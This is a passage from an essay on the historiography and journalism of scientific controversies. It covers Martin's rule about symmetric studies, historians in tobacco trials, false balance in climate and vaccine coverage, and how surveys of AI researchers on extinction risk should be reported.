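These reactions have other possible explanations, however. Martin gave the proponents' assumptions more attention than the critics', reasoning that the proponents had more credibility, and people often dislike long discussions of their own weak points. He had also already taken a position. In *Critique of nuclear extinction*, Martin (1982) had told fellow peace activists that a major nuclear war would probably kill 400 to 450 million people directly, that there was no good evidence it would kill everyone, and that exaggeration was hurting their cause. A proponent who knew this might have been wary of anything he wrote next.

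### Historians in court

Tobacco companies turned to historians, as one would expect from Martin's reply to Ashmore. By early 2010, forty historians had testified for the industry and three against it, according to The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians*.

*Everyone knew but no one had proof* (Proctor 2006) describes two arguments that historians made when testifying for the tobacco companies. Some said the public had always known smoking was harmful, so smokers had only themselves to blame. Medical historians said "honest doubts" had persisted among doctors long after the 1950s, so the companies had acted responsibly in saying there was no proof. Robert Proctor, a historian at Stanford, was one of the three historians who testified against the companies.

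The appeal to honest doubts resembles the symmetric historian's refusal to use hindsight, and at least one witness defended himself on similar grounds. Kenneth Ludmerer, a historian of medicine who testified for Philip Morris, told the magazine that he had hoped the industry would lose but "considered it honorable to stand up for doing history properly". He said he had earned perhaps $500,000 from this work.

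Much of the testimony fell short of proper historical work. Under cross-examination, the industry's historians admitted that they hadn't looked at the companies' own archives. Richard Abrams, a historian at Berkeley, was tentatively sympathetic to the companies' position for the years after 1965, but he asked to see their records before he agreed to testify. The lawyers offered him a selection, and he turned them down.

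A Canadian trial revealed more of what the historians had left out. Two of them testified in Quebec in 2013 that newspapers had carried a great many warnings about smoking. They relied on clippings that history students had gathered for the tobacco companies. The students were supposed to skip cigarette advertisements but copied them anyway, and the court's rules put the whole collection on the record. For *The 'common knowledge' of Quebecers*, Callard (2015) sorted 9,765 items from 1950 to 1989. She found 3,521 advertisements for cigarette brands and 2,830 items that mentioned health, 144 of which denied or questioned the danger. Callard works for an anti-smoking group and sorted the items alone, but the judge also objected that the historians had left out the advertisements. He refused to "give any credence" to the two historians on when smokers should have known the risks.

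These cases support only part of Martin's prediction. The side with less cognitive authority did recruit historians. But a fully symmetric history would have required examining why the industry's scientists doubted the evidence and who was paying them, and the companies' lawyers wouldn't let Abrams do that. The companies wanted only a history that treated the old doubts with respect. Money also mattered more than Martin allowed, because smokers' lawyers mostly worked alone and couldn't match the companies' recruiting.

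In the other court case, the scholar was of little use to the side that recruited him. In 2005 a school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, went to trial over whether biology classes could mention intelligent design, the idea that an unidentified designer produced life on earth. The board's lawyers called Steve Fuller, the sociologist who later embraced post-truth. He testified that introducing the idea in schools could help it gain wider acceptance among mainstream scientists, according to the Associated Press report *Backer of 'Intelligent Design' Testifies*.

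The board lost. *Anti-social Epistemologies* (Edmond and Mercer, 2006) reproduces the ten passages of the judgment that refer to Fuller, and in most of them the judge used his words against the people who had called him. The judge cited him to support the points that intelligent design is a form of creationism and that its supporters had done no scientific research or testing. Outside the courtroom, a website that favoured intelligent design used Fuller's work to argue that the trial had been educational. But William Lynch (2021), in *Behind the Screens*, thinks the testimony did more for Fuller's own campaign to criticise science than for intelligent design.

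Fuller was arguing for a cause, so Dover is a poor test of what happens to a neutral study. Still, the case shows that the side that seeks a scholar's help may not be the side that benefits from it, a distinction the rule does not make.

### How well does the rule hold up?

The best evidence against the rule is in *Captives of Controversy* itself. In the late 1970s James Petersen and Gerald Markle studied laetrile, an alternative cancer treatment that orthodox doctors rejected. They described their approach as "causal, impartial and symmetrical" and gave both sides equal time. Under the rule, laetrile's supporters should have used the work, because they had much less scientific credibility. Instead, the American Cancer Society drew on it for its list of unproven treatments, and a well-known campaigner against quack medicine used it too.

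Scott and colleagues reply that Petersen and Markle weren't symmetrical, because they described laetrile's supporters as using political tactics and its opponents as using scientific ones, and took care to deny that the two sides had similar legitimacy. This may be a fair criticism, but it could also make the rule impossible to refute, since anyone can decide afterwards that a study that helped the orthodox side wasn't symmetrical enough. A more useful lesson is that one sentence telling readers the two sides don't have equal standing may change who finds a study useful. Petersen and Markle gave both sides a hearing but told readers this, and they ended up helping the side with more standing.

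Martin's 1998 defence of the rule rests on seven cases, all of which he finds compatible with it. Five come from his own work or that of his two co-authors, and three of those are the disputes that first suggested the rule, so they can't also test it. The list leaves out laetrile. Nobody has run a proper test, which would mean listing even-handed studies before finding out how people received them. Researchers whom partisans ignored also have less reason to write about the experience.

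Even where the rule holds, it covers only who uses a study, and a study can be used without influencing the dispute. While Pauling was citing Richards in his lectures, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, was preparing a report on unconventional cancer treatments. Richards told the office about her work, but its draft mentioned neither that work nor Pauling and Cameron's criticisms of the trials. Opponents of fluoridation circulated Martin's papers, but he offers no evidence that this changed any town's vote. None of Scott, Richards and Martin's three cases shows a researcher significantly changing the course of a controversy, though they suggest that one can.

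### Is a method neutral if its effects aren't?

Collins accepted most of this, having lived through it. In *Captives and Victims* (1991) he called the three authors "almost entirely right" about the researcher's predicament and agreed that partisans will take a neutral analyst to be on the underdog's side. But he thought they had confused how someone does research with what happens to it afterwards. A sociologist who finds more poverty than the government admits will look like a subversive, but that doesn't make the finding biased. Researchers who dislike the likely effects of their work can stop, as some physicists did with nuclear weapons. Collins didn't mind giving comfort to parapsychologists, though he worried about helping charlatans.

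Martin, Richards and Scott (1991) replied in *Who's a Captive?* that Collins had conceded the main point. If researchers know that a symmetrical method usually helps the side with less credibility, choosing that method isn't neutral.

Collins is right that an umpire who fairly applies a rule favouring tall players isn't cheating. Martin and his colleagues are right that whoever picked the rule, knowing whom it favoured, helped produce the result. But their argument applies just as well to one-sided history, which they say supports the side with more authority. If every method helps somebody, historians can't choose one for being neutral in its effects.

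In 1996, Dick Pels wanted a position between Collins's neutrality and Martin's politics. As Martin reports it, Pels thought that serious criticism requires scholars to keep some professional distance from the parties. Martin said this sounded good in principle but asked how many fields have that distance, given who pays for research. The tobacco trials give both men some support, because distance would have helped and most of the historians who testified had given theirs up for money.

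Martin's critics also objected that he took the two sides in a dispute for granted and that nobody can know in advance how people will use a study. He accepted both points and called the rule "a fairly reliable starting point". That description seems about right for predicting how a researcher will be received, but too generous for predicting the effects of the research.

### The prediction for a live dispute

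The rule roughly predicts how each side will treat a historian who writes about a dispute before it is over. The side with less cognitive authority will open its files, answer letters and quote the finished history as independent support. The side with more will be slower to help and quicker to call the historian biased. The laetrile studies suggest that these reactions are less likely if the historian also tells readers the relative standing of the two sides.

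Applying the forecast to AI risk requires knowing which camp has less cognitive authority. Wealth and political power don't settle this, since the Pentagon had plenty of both and still had less scientific standing than Sagan's side. The answer may also differ by country or decade. The camp with less standing on the technical question, whether it warns of an AI catastrophe or dismisses the danger, is the one likely to make use of an even-handed history.

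## What happens when audiences are shown two sides as equals?

Most people who read about a scientific dispute have no side in it and rarely have the time or training to weigh the evidence, so they look at what the experts believe. Researchers have studied how news reports that treat two sides as equals affect these readers, mostly using reports about climate change and vaccines.

### From balance to false balance

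Journalists in Britain and America learn to balance their stories. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) uses the media scholar Robert Entman's definition of balance, under which a reporter covering a significant dispute should present legitimate spokespeople for each side and give them "roughly equal attention". *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) dates the norm to the first half of the twentieth century, when journalists wanted to look like neutral professionals and thought citizens should hear both cases and decide for themselves.

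Balance also saves time. A reporter on a deadline who can't tell which of two scientists is right can quote both. Boykoff and Boykoff (2007) add that reporters' taste for personalities, drama and novelty pushes them towards balance, presumably because a quarrel between two people makes a better story than a committee's report.

The journalist Ross Gelbspan thought the norm of balance was a sound check on bias in politics but caused trouble in science, where competing views may not have equal scientific weight. The norm can fail in politics too. Terzian describes a case from the 2019 British election, when the Conservative Party said it was building 40 new hospitals. Public documents showed that it wasn't. The BBC's fact-checkers reported this on its website, but its main evening television news just set Boris Johnson's claim beside a rebuttal from Jeremy Corbyn.

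### Two counts of climate coverage

Boykoff and Boykoff searched four leading American newspapers for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 and sampled 636, of which 340 dealt with whether people were causing the warming. They took scientific opinion mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

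About 53 per cent of the 340 stories gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that nature alone explained it. Another 35 per cent included both views but stressed the human contribution, an approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. In one balanced story from 1995, the *Washington Post* quoted a London weather forecaster who expected the greenhouse theory to go down as "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century".

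At first, in 1988 and 1989, most newspaper stories stressed the human contribution to global warming. Then a small group of sceptics became well known, and politicians who often relied on the sceptics' findings overtook scientists as the most quoted sources.

Boykoff and Boykoff count balanced stories as out of step with science from 1990 onwards, but the IPCC finding they quote, that people were having a "discernible" effect on the climate, dates from the mid-1990s. Scientific opinion was getting firmer during these years, so they may be too hard on a reporter who quoted both sides in 1991.

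Boykoff and Boykoff also counted 367 stories about what to do about climate change. In 78 per cent of these, reporters gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or compulsory ones, which Boykoff and Boykoff also called biased. The journalist John Fleck objected, in Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008), that they had confused what scientists know with what a country ought to do about it. By then Maxwell Boykoff seemed to agree, writing in an article Fleck quotes that there was clear consensus on the human contribution, but that whether climate change was a "serious threat" was a judgement call and worth debating. Fleck's objection does not affect the count of stories about causes, which he accepted had revealed a real problem.

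That count is now old, but McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, found 808 citations of the 2004 paper since 2016 and say that people often use it as evidence of a continuing problem. The team, which included Maxwell Boykoff, took a new sample of 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019 and kept the 2,662 that dealt with the cause of climate change.

| | Boykoff and Boykoff | McAllister and colleagues |
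|---|---|---|
| Years | 1988–2002 | 2005–2019 |
| Newspapers | 4, all American | 17, in five countries |
| Kinds of article | News stories | News, editorials and letters |
| Articles on the cause of warming | 340 | 2,662 |
| Treated both views about equally | 53% | 150 (6%) |
| Stressed the human contribution | 35% | 2,397 (90%) |
| Doubted or played down the human contribution | 6% | 113 (4%) |
| Presented only the human contribution | 6% | 2 (under 1%) |

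The two studies cover different newspapers, countries and kinds of article, so they don't give a clean before-and-after comparison. But both include the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and in the later study only 7 and 4 per cent of their articles, respectively, treated the two views as equals. Differences in method probably can't explain a drop that large.

McAllister and colleagues conclude that it is time to "retire blanket statements" about the dominance of balance in climate coverage. The 2004 figure supports the claim that leading American newspapers once misrepresented the science in this way, but not that they still do. The problem has survived in places. A fifth of the relevant articles in Canada's *National Post* doubted or played down the human contribution, and accuracy across all the newspapers fell to 82 per cent in 2010, after hackers released climate scientists'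 emails. Bohr (2020), in *Reporting on climate change*, warns that prestige newspapers may not represent newspapers in general, and neither count covers television or social media. The old result nonetheless persists in the literature. Terzian lists McAllister and colleagues among researchers who have documented the persistence of false balance, although their main finding was that it had largely disappeared from the newspapers they studied.

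### What equal treatment does to readers

Neither count measures how the articles affected readers. An earlier post on Inkstain cites surveys in which the American public already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, despite years of balanced coverage. Experiments are a better way to measure the effect, because researchers can vary the balance and keep everything else the same.

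Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, designed his study to make it easy for people to avoid being misled. He chose four policy statements that a panel of leading American economists had voted on, two on which they nearly all agreed and two on which they were divided. For example, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2 per cent disagreed. The panel was split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38 per cent agreeing and 36 per cent disagreeing.

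Koehler analysed answers from 393 Americans recruited online. Each participant saw one statement with the exact percentages. Some also read a short comment from one economist on each side, and knew that Koehler had chosen the comments to show both sides.

The comments made people think the economists agreed less, mainly on statements where the economists did agree. They made little difference on statements that divided the economists. People who had read comments on a near-unanimous statement were also less inclined to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. This happened even though the percentages were on the same screen and one of the dissenters barely disagreed. Asked about letting taxis charge more at busy times, that economist wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose."

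Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments with film reviews. People estimated a film's overall score from a count of its good, mixed and bad reviews. Those who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews were slightly worse at telling good films from mediocre ones. In the first experiment, they gave the good films an average of 88 out of 100, while people who saw only the count gave them 90. The effect was larger when Koehler asked people to rate each excerpt, so that they had to read it.

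These were five-minute online tasks about subjects few people feel strongly about. Koehler also mainly measured what participants thought the experts believed, rather than what the participants believed themselves.

Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When fairness is flawed*, studied climate change, a topic people do have strong feelings about. In three experiments, people who read a contrarian view thought experts agreed less, even if they also read the consensus view and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. But the effect disappeared in people who then read a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence telling the audience how expert opinion or evidence divides between the positions. Some of them even believed in climate change more than they had before. Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, had reported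 a more modest benefit, finding that such statements can remove some of the uncertainty that a lopsided dispute creates.

Koehler's percentages were also a weight-of-evidence statement, and a very precise one, yet readers who saw them were still somewhat swayed by two clashing comments. This doesn't contradict Imundo and Rapp, because Koehler showed the percentages to everyone and so couldn't measure how much they helped. A plain statement of where the experts stand probably undoes much of the damage, though perhaps not all of it.

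Giving the better-supported side more room seems to help much less. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, ran three experiments with 887 participants, nearly all students at German universities. Participants watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease and were less keen on the vaccine afterwards. Their support fell about as much when five advocates of vaccination faced one denier as when three faced three, even in the experiment where all the guests spoke. A short explanation of false balance before the debate helped a little, and a direct rebuttal of the denier helped more.

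The minority view gained from being heard both in the climate experiments, where it was reassuring, and in the vaccine debate, where it was alarming because the denier questioned whether the vaccine was safe. Students became warier of the vaccine, which can't be explained by David Rapp's suggestion, in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, that people who hear both sides tend to prefer the more comforting one. Balance seems to favour whichever side has less expert support, rather than dismissal or alarm as such, much as Scott, Richards and Martin found with the partisans who welcomed their research.

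### Why a sensible reader goes wrong

Terzian, a philosopher in Lisbon, argues that readers misled by false balance may be reasoning well. She imagines someone who finds an unsigned painting and takes it to two art historians. One thinks it is by a famous painter and the other disagrees. The finder knows nothing about art and has no reason to trust one historian more than the other, so the sensible thing is to treat the question as open.

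Now suppose the owner reads about such a painting in a newspaper. The reporter quotes both historians but leaves out that one of them used a method the vast majority of art historians consider unreliable. The owner reasons as before and gets the wrong answer, because the article omits a fact the reporter knew or could have found out.

Terzian calls a report of disagreement *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about the evidence. The many people who can't examine climate data can still notice that a respected broadcaster has invited two people to argue about it. In 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on the question "Is climate change real?", and Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, refused to appear opposite a climate change denier. The station found a replacement and went ahead. Terzian thinks a listener could reasonably infer from the invitation that the denier was worth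 hearing, and from the debate that the evidence hadn't settled the matter.

When a question looks unsettled, a cautious listener will put off making up their mind, even without concluding that the evidence divides evenly. Terzian says in a footnote that she isn't claiming listeners draw that conclusion. She blames the BBC more than the listener, because it had received enough complaints about false balance to foresee this.

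She also doubts that later corrections are enough, because a reputable platform gives a speaker credibility whatever anyone says afterwards. Imundo and Rapp's results suggest that she is too pessimistic, at least when readers get the correction straight away.

When experts really are divided, inferring disagreement from a two-sided account is sound. A reader who hears from an economist on each side of the minimum wage question and concludes that economists disagree about it is right. If the reporter had quoted only one of them to avoid false balance, the reader would have come away with the wrong idea.

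### Does the campaign against false balance shut out real disagreement?

Some critics think journalists now make that opposite mistake. In *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, an early reply to the 2004 paper, the Competitive Enterprise Institute accused Boykoff and Boykoff of arguing for censorship. The institute had an interest in the matter, since Boykoff and Boykoff had named it as an industry lobby group.

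Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who writes about climate policy, makes the more careful complaint that reporters now usually leave out the many legitimate disagreements among experts in climate science. He thinks the idea that balance is bias began with a perception that climate sceptics got too much attention, then grew to cover any view outside a story preferred by a group of academics, journalists and campaigners.

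Pielke's evidence for this is indirect. He cites a study by Marie-Elodie Perga and colleagues of 51,230 climate papers from 2020, about 2 per cent of which got more than 20 media mentions. Those papers came mainly from six journals, and the coverage leaned towards the natural sciences and large-scale effects at the end of the century. This is good evidence that reporters like big, dramatic findings. But Pielke doesn't count the dissenting experts whom reporters ignored, so he hasn't shown that fear of false balance is the reason. McAllister and colleagues can't settle the question either, because they looked only at what articles said about the cause of climate change.

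Pielke's criticism of the idea itself is stronger. When Boykoff and Boykoff counted stories about what to do, they treated a political disagreement as a departure from science, which is a good example of what he objects to. Maxwell Boykoff's later position addresses much of this criticism. He wrote in 2008 that the media shouldn't treat all aspects of climate change equally, because experts largely agree about some and have worthwhile arguments about others.

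### Would readers of a history draw the same conclusion?

No participants in these experiments read a history, so applying the results to histories involves some guesswork. Guests in a broadcast debate argue about who is right, whereas a historian usually tries to explain why people believed what they did and seldom asks the reader to pick a side.

Readers may choose a side even when an account presents both as equals. Terzian considers a broadcaster who quotes a climate denier only to show what sort of person he is, assuming that the audience already knows he is wrong. Listeners who know this will take the report as information about the denier, but others will take it as information about the climate, and the broadcaster can't control who is listening.

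The same thing could happen with books. Someone who reads Shapin and Schaffer on Boyle and Hobbes probably learned about air pressure at school, so they can enjoy Hobbes's reasons without wondering whether he was right. Readers of an even-handed history of a live dispute have no such knowledge. If a careful scholar finds reasons and motives on both sides, these readers could easily conclude that the evidence is divided too.

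A history is also much longer than the brief comments and mock debates in these experiments. The extra length might give readers enough of the arguments to judge for themselves, or it might just make both sides look more respectable. The experiments can't show which is more likely.

If the vaccine debate is any guide, where extra guests didn't help, a historian can't correct the impression that two sides are equal by giving the better-supported one more pages. A sentence about how the experts divide would probably do more. Petersen and Markle included something like this in their study of laetrile, and it was the American Cancer Society that found their work useful.

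### What a charge of false balance needs

The historian needs to know how experts are divided before writing that sentence, and so does anyone who accuses the historian of leaving it out. An article that quotes one economist for and one against would fairly summarize economists' opinion on the minimum wage but misrepresent it on the carbon tax, and readers couldn't tell which from the article alone.

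Every charge of false balance therefore depends on an independent measure of where expert opinion or the evidence lies. Koehler used the economists' votes, and Boykoff and Boykoff used the IPCC. Schmid and colleagues invented the disease in their study, so they could decide what the health authorities recommended.

The measure of expert opinion must concern the same question as the report, since scientists who agree about what is warming the planet may disagree about what to do. It must also date from the same time, or the critic is judging with hindsight. Even then, a count of experts is only a stand-in for the evidence, and a poor one if few of them have studied the question. Anyone who wants to accuse a reporter on AI or a historian of AI risk of false balance has to produce such a measure first.

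## Is there an expert view of AI risk that equal treatment could misrepresent?

People who want to show what experts think about AI risk usually cite a survey from the autumn of 2023. Kauk (2026) still used it as a benchmark in November 2026, in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which put one of the survey's questions to 241 language models. Kauk thinks the models probably echo published polls of experts, so their answers shouldn't count as a second opinion.

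### What AI researchers said in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sent a survey to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 per cent, or 2,778, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to four questions about the worst outcomes.

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
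|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

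The means are higher than the median, which is the middle answer, because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. About 68 per cent thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction.

The numbers are rough. The median estimate was higher for extinction through losing control of AI than for extinction from AI by any route, even though the first is only one case of the second. Different people answered the two questions, and the mention of losing control probably pushed estimates up. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked.

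Some AI researchers dislike the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich says the survey focuses on how much people should worry, when it should focus on careful analysis of the risks. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

Other critics suspect that worried researchers were keener to reply. Grace, in *FAQ*, answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that AI Impacts paid people to take part. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so a surplus of worried respondents can't explain the result. But their answer also raises the possibility that 5 per cent is what people write when they have no idea and don't want to rule something out. Grace doesn't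 treat the figures as reliable forecasts, and values them mainly because they disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

### Where the 3 per cent comes from

A much smaller figure also circulates, that only 3 per cent of AI researchers name extinction as their top worry. It comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories and put 3.4 per cent of them under existential risk.

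The survey is older than its publication date suggests. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The survey also had a lower response rate than the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 per cent, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, but the responses they analysed come to about 4 per cent of those invited, the figure Grace uses.

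No single worry dominated the answers. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Privacy accounted for 4 per cent and environmental harm for 1.3 per cent, which does not mean that AI researchers think privacy is safe. Several other categories overlap with existential risk. Another 4 per cent worried about aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control, 1.6 per cent about unspecified dangers and 1 per cent about people losing their power to act. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 10 per cent, about the same as misuse, though some of the answers may have nothing to do with catastrophe.

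Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story". The subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes further than the survey question could support, because people can be concerned about several things and name only one.

Suppose someone asks a hundred sixty-year-olds what worries them most. Many will mention money or their children, and perhaps three will say a heart attack. If they are then asked how likely they are to have one in the next twenty years, forty of the hundred might say at least 10 per cent. These answers are consistent, because people often worry most about things that are likely, close at hand or already happening, and a one-in-ten chance of disaster can rank well below those.

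In the AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven worrying scenarios they rated. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 or 10 per cent.

O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities, which they think hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their result is a good correction to any report that AI researchers spend most of their time worrying about extinction, but it doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is.

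The 2023 figures have also been exaggerated in the opposite direction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, asserts "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Part of its evidence is that 38 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, but the other 62 per cent gave it a lower chance.

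### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the most recent figures from a large panel. In May and June 2026 the institute asked AI experts for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked them to assume either slow progress, with AI still only a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, with AI matching or beating the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

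| Median expert forecast of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers are much smaller than those in another recent study. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts read one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5 per cent, assuming nobody took extra precautions.

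The gap comes mainly from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, while a threshold of a tenth of humanity means more than 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few high answers can raise. Putting "experts see a 21 per cent chance of AI catastrophe" next to "experts see a 1 per cent chance" would suggest strong disagreement when there may be hardly any.

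The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments commissioned, is the closest thing AI has to the climate panel's assessments. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 edition concluded that current systems weren't capable of making humanity lose control. This counts against the claim that today's chatbots are about to take over, but the warnings are mostly about later systems.

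### Fast progress and catastrophe are separate claims

People who warn about AI usually claim that it will soon become extremely capable and that extremely capable AI could cause a catastrophe. By late 2026, the first claim had largely come true.

Researchers in the 2023 survey collectively forecast that AI would take about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two years later a quarter of the experts on another panel gave only a 30 per cent chance of this by 2040. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems.

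The second claim remains open. A sceptic who was wrong about the speed of progress could still be right about the outcome, because machines that can prove hard theorems might obey their owners, or people might keep those machines away from anything dangerous.

The two claims are connected, though, because the experts in the 2026 panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress was rapid. Anyone who shared their view and then saw progress speed up should have raised their estimate from 2 per cent towards 10, a large increase that still leaves a catastrophe unlikely.

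Some of the best-known current positions differ mainly over what follows from rapid progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, its forecasters all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at nearly everything before 2028. Because these forecasts are about capability, the group will deserve more trust about the pace of AI if they come true, but it won't have shown that people will lose control.

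Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that its effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. A programme that divided its guests into the worried and the sceptical would probably count them as sceptics, though it would be unfair to group them with people who think AI is all hype.

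The most alarming estimates in 2026 came from people at the AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on keeping AI systems to human intentions, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment methods.

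*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown.

These people know the systems well, and Coxon gave up a job. But they aren't a representative sample, because they came to public attention by speaking out. Their estimates also have different dates and conditions, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone giving such an estimate is "just making a wild guess".

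### How this differs from climate change

Boykoff and Boykoff could check newspaper coverage against a firm finding about the cause of global warming. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so the evidence about the risk consists of arguments and the behaviour of weaker systems.

AI researchers also give their answers as probabilities, which makes it hard to sort them into sides. If 5 per cent of climate scientists doubted that people cause warming, they would be a small group of dissenters. A median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction means that a typical researcher thinks it probably won't happen but might, not that one researcher in twenty expects it.

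Such researchers don't fit well on either side of a debate about whether AI will destroy humanity. Most would say no, and many would add that a 5 per cent chance is far too high. In the 2023 survey, 64 per cent gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one.

Experts on AI risk are also harder to identify than experts on climate change. People who build AI know how it works, but Grace and colleagues admit that this doesn't make them good forecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety research. The specialists who do know those ideas often chose the field because they were already worried. People with a record of accurate forecasts could also count as experts, though they may know less about the technology. Climate science had disputes about expertise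 too, but an established discipline studied the cause of warming, and no discipline has the same standing on the long-term effects of machines that don't exist yet.

### One programme, several verdicts

Suppose a broadcaster invites one worried expert and one unworried expert, gives them equal time and says nothing about what other experts think. Whether this misleads viewers depends on what the guests disagree about and whom they represent.

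| What the guests disagree about | Whom they represent | How that group answered | Effect of equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the chance of extinction or disempowerment is at least 10% | AI researchers, 2023 | 41–51% said it was | Roughly fair |
| Whether extinction is the most worrying thing about AI | AI researchers, 2024 | 3% named it | Greatly exaggerates support for the worried guest |
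| Whether society should give AI safety research more priority | AI researchers, 2023 | 70% said it should | Exaggerates support for the unworried guest |
| Whether there is at least a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow | Expert panel, 2026 | Median of 2% | Exaggerates support for the worried guest |
| The same, if progress is rapid | The same panel | Median of 10% | Roughly fair |
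| Whether the chance of extinction or disempowerment is at least 10% | Audience at a Harvard event | Median of about 50% | Exaggerates support for the unworried guest |

The last row is from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which used a slightly altered version of an AI Impacts question. People who go to an event about AI risk are not a representative sample of any wider group, but a campaigner could call them informed members of the public and cite a figure ten times the researchers' median.

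The broadcaster's choice of guests matters too. Only one in ten of the 2023 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 per cent or more, so a guest who is nearly certain of doom represents very few of them. A guest who thinks the danger is slight represents many more, since about 42 per cent put the chance below 5 per cent, though that group includes people who said 3 per cent as well as people who said zero.

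An accusation of false balance is therefore right about some of these programmes and wrong about others. Historians could avoid most of this problem by reporting the question researchers were asked along with the figure they gave. They might write, for example, that AI researchers in 2023 typically put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 per cent, though their answers varied widely, and that a year later few researchers called this their main worry.

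### Who has had the authority to speak

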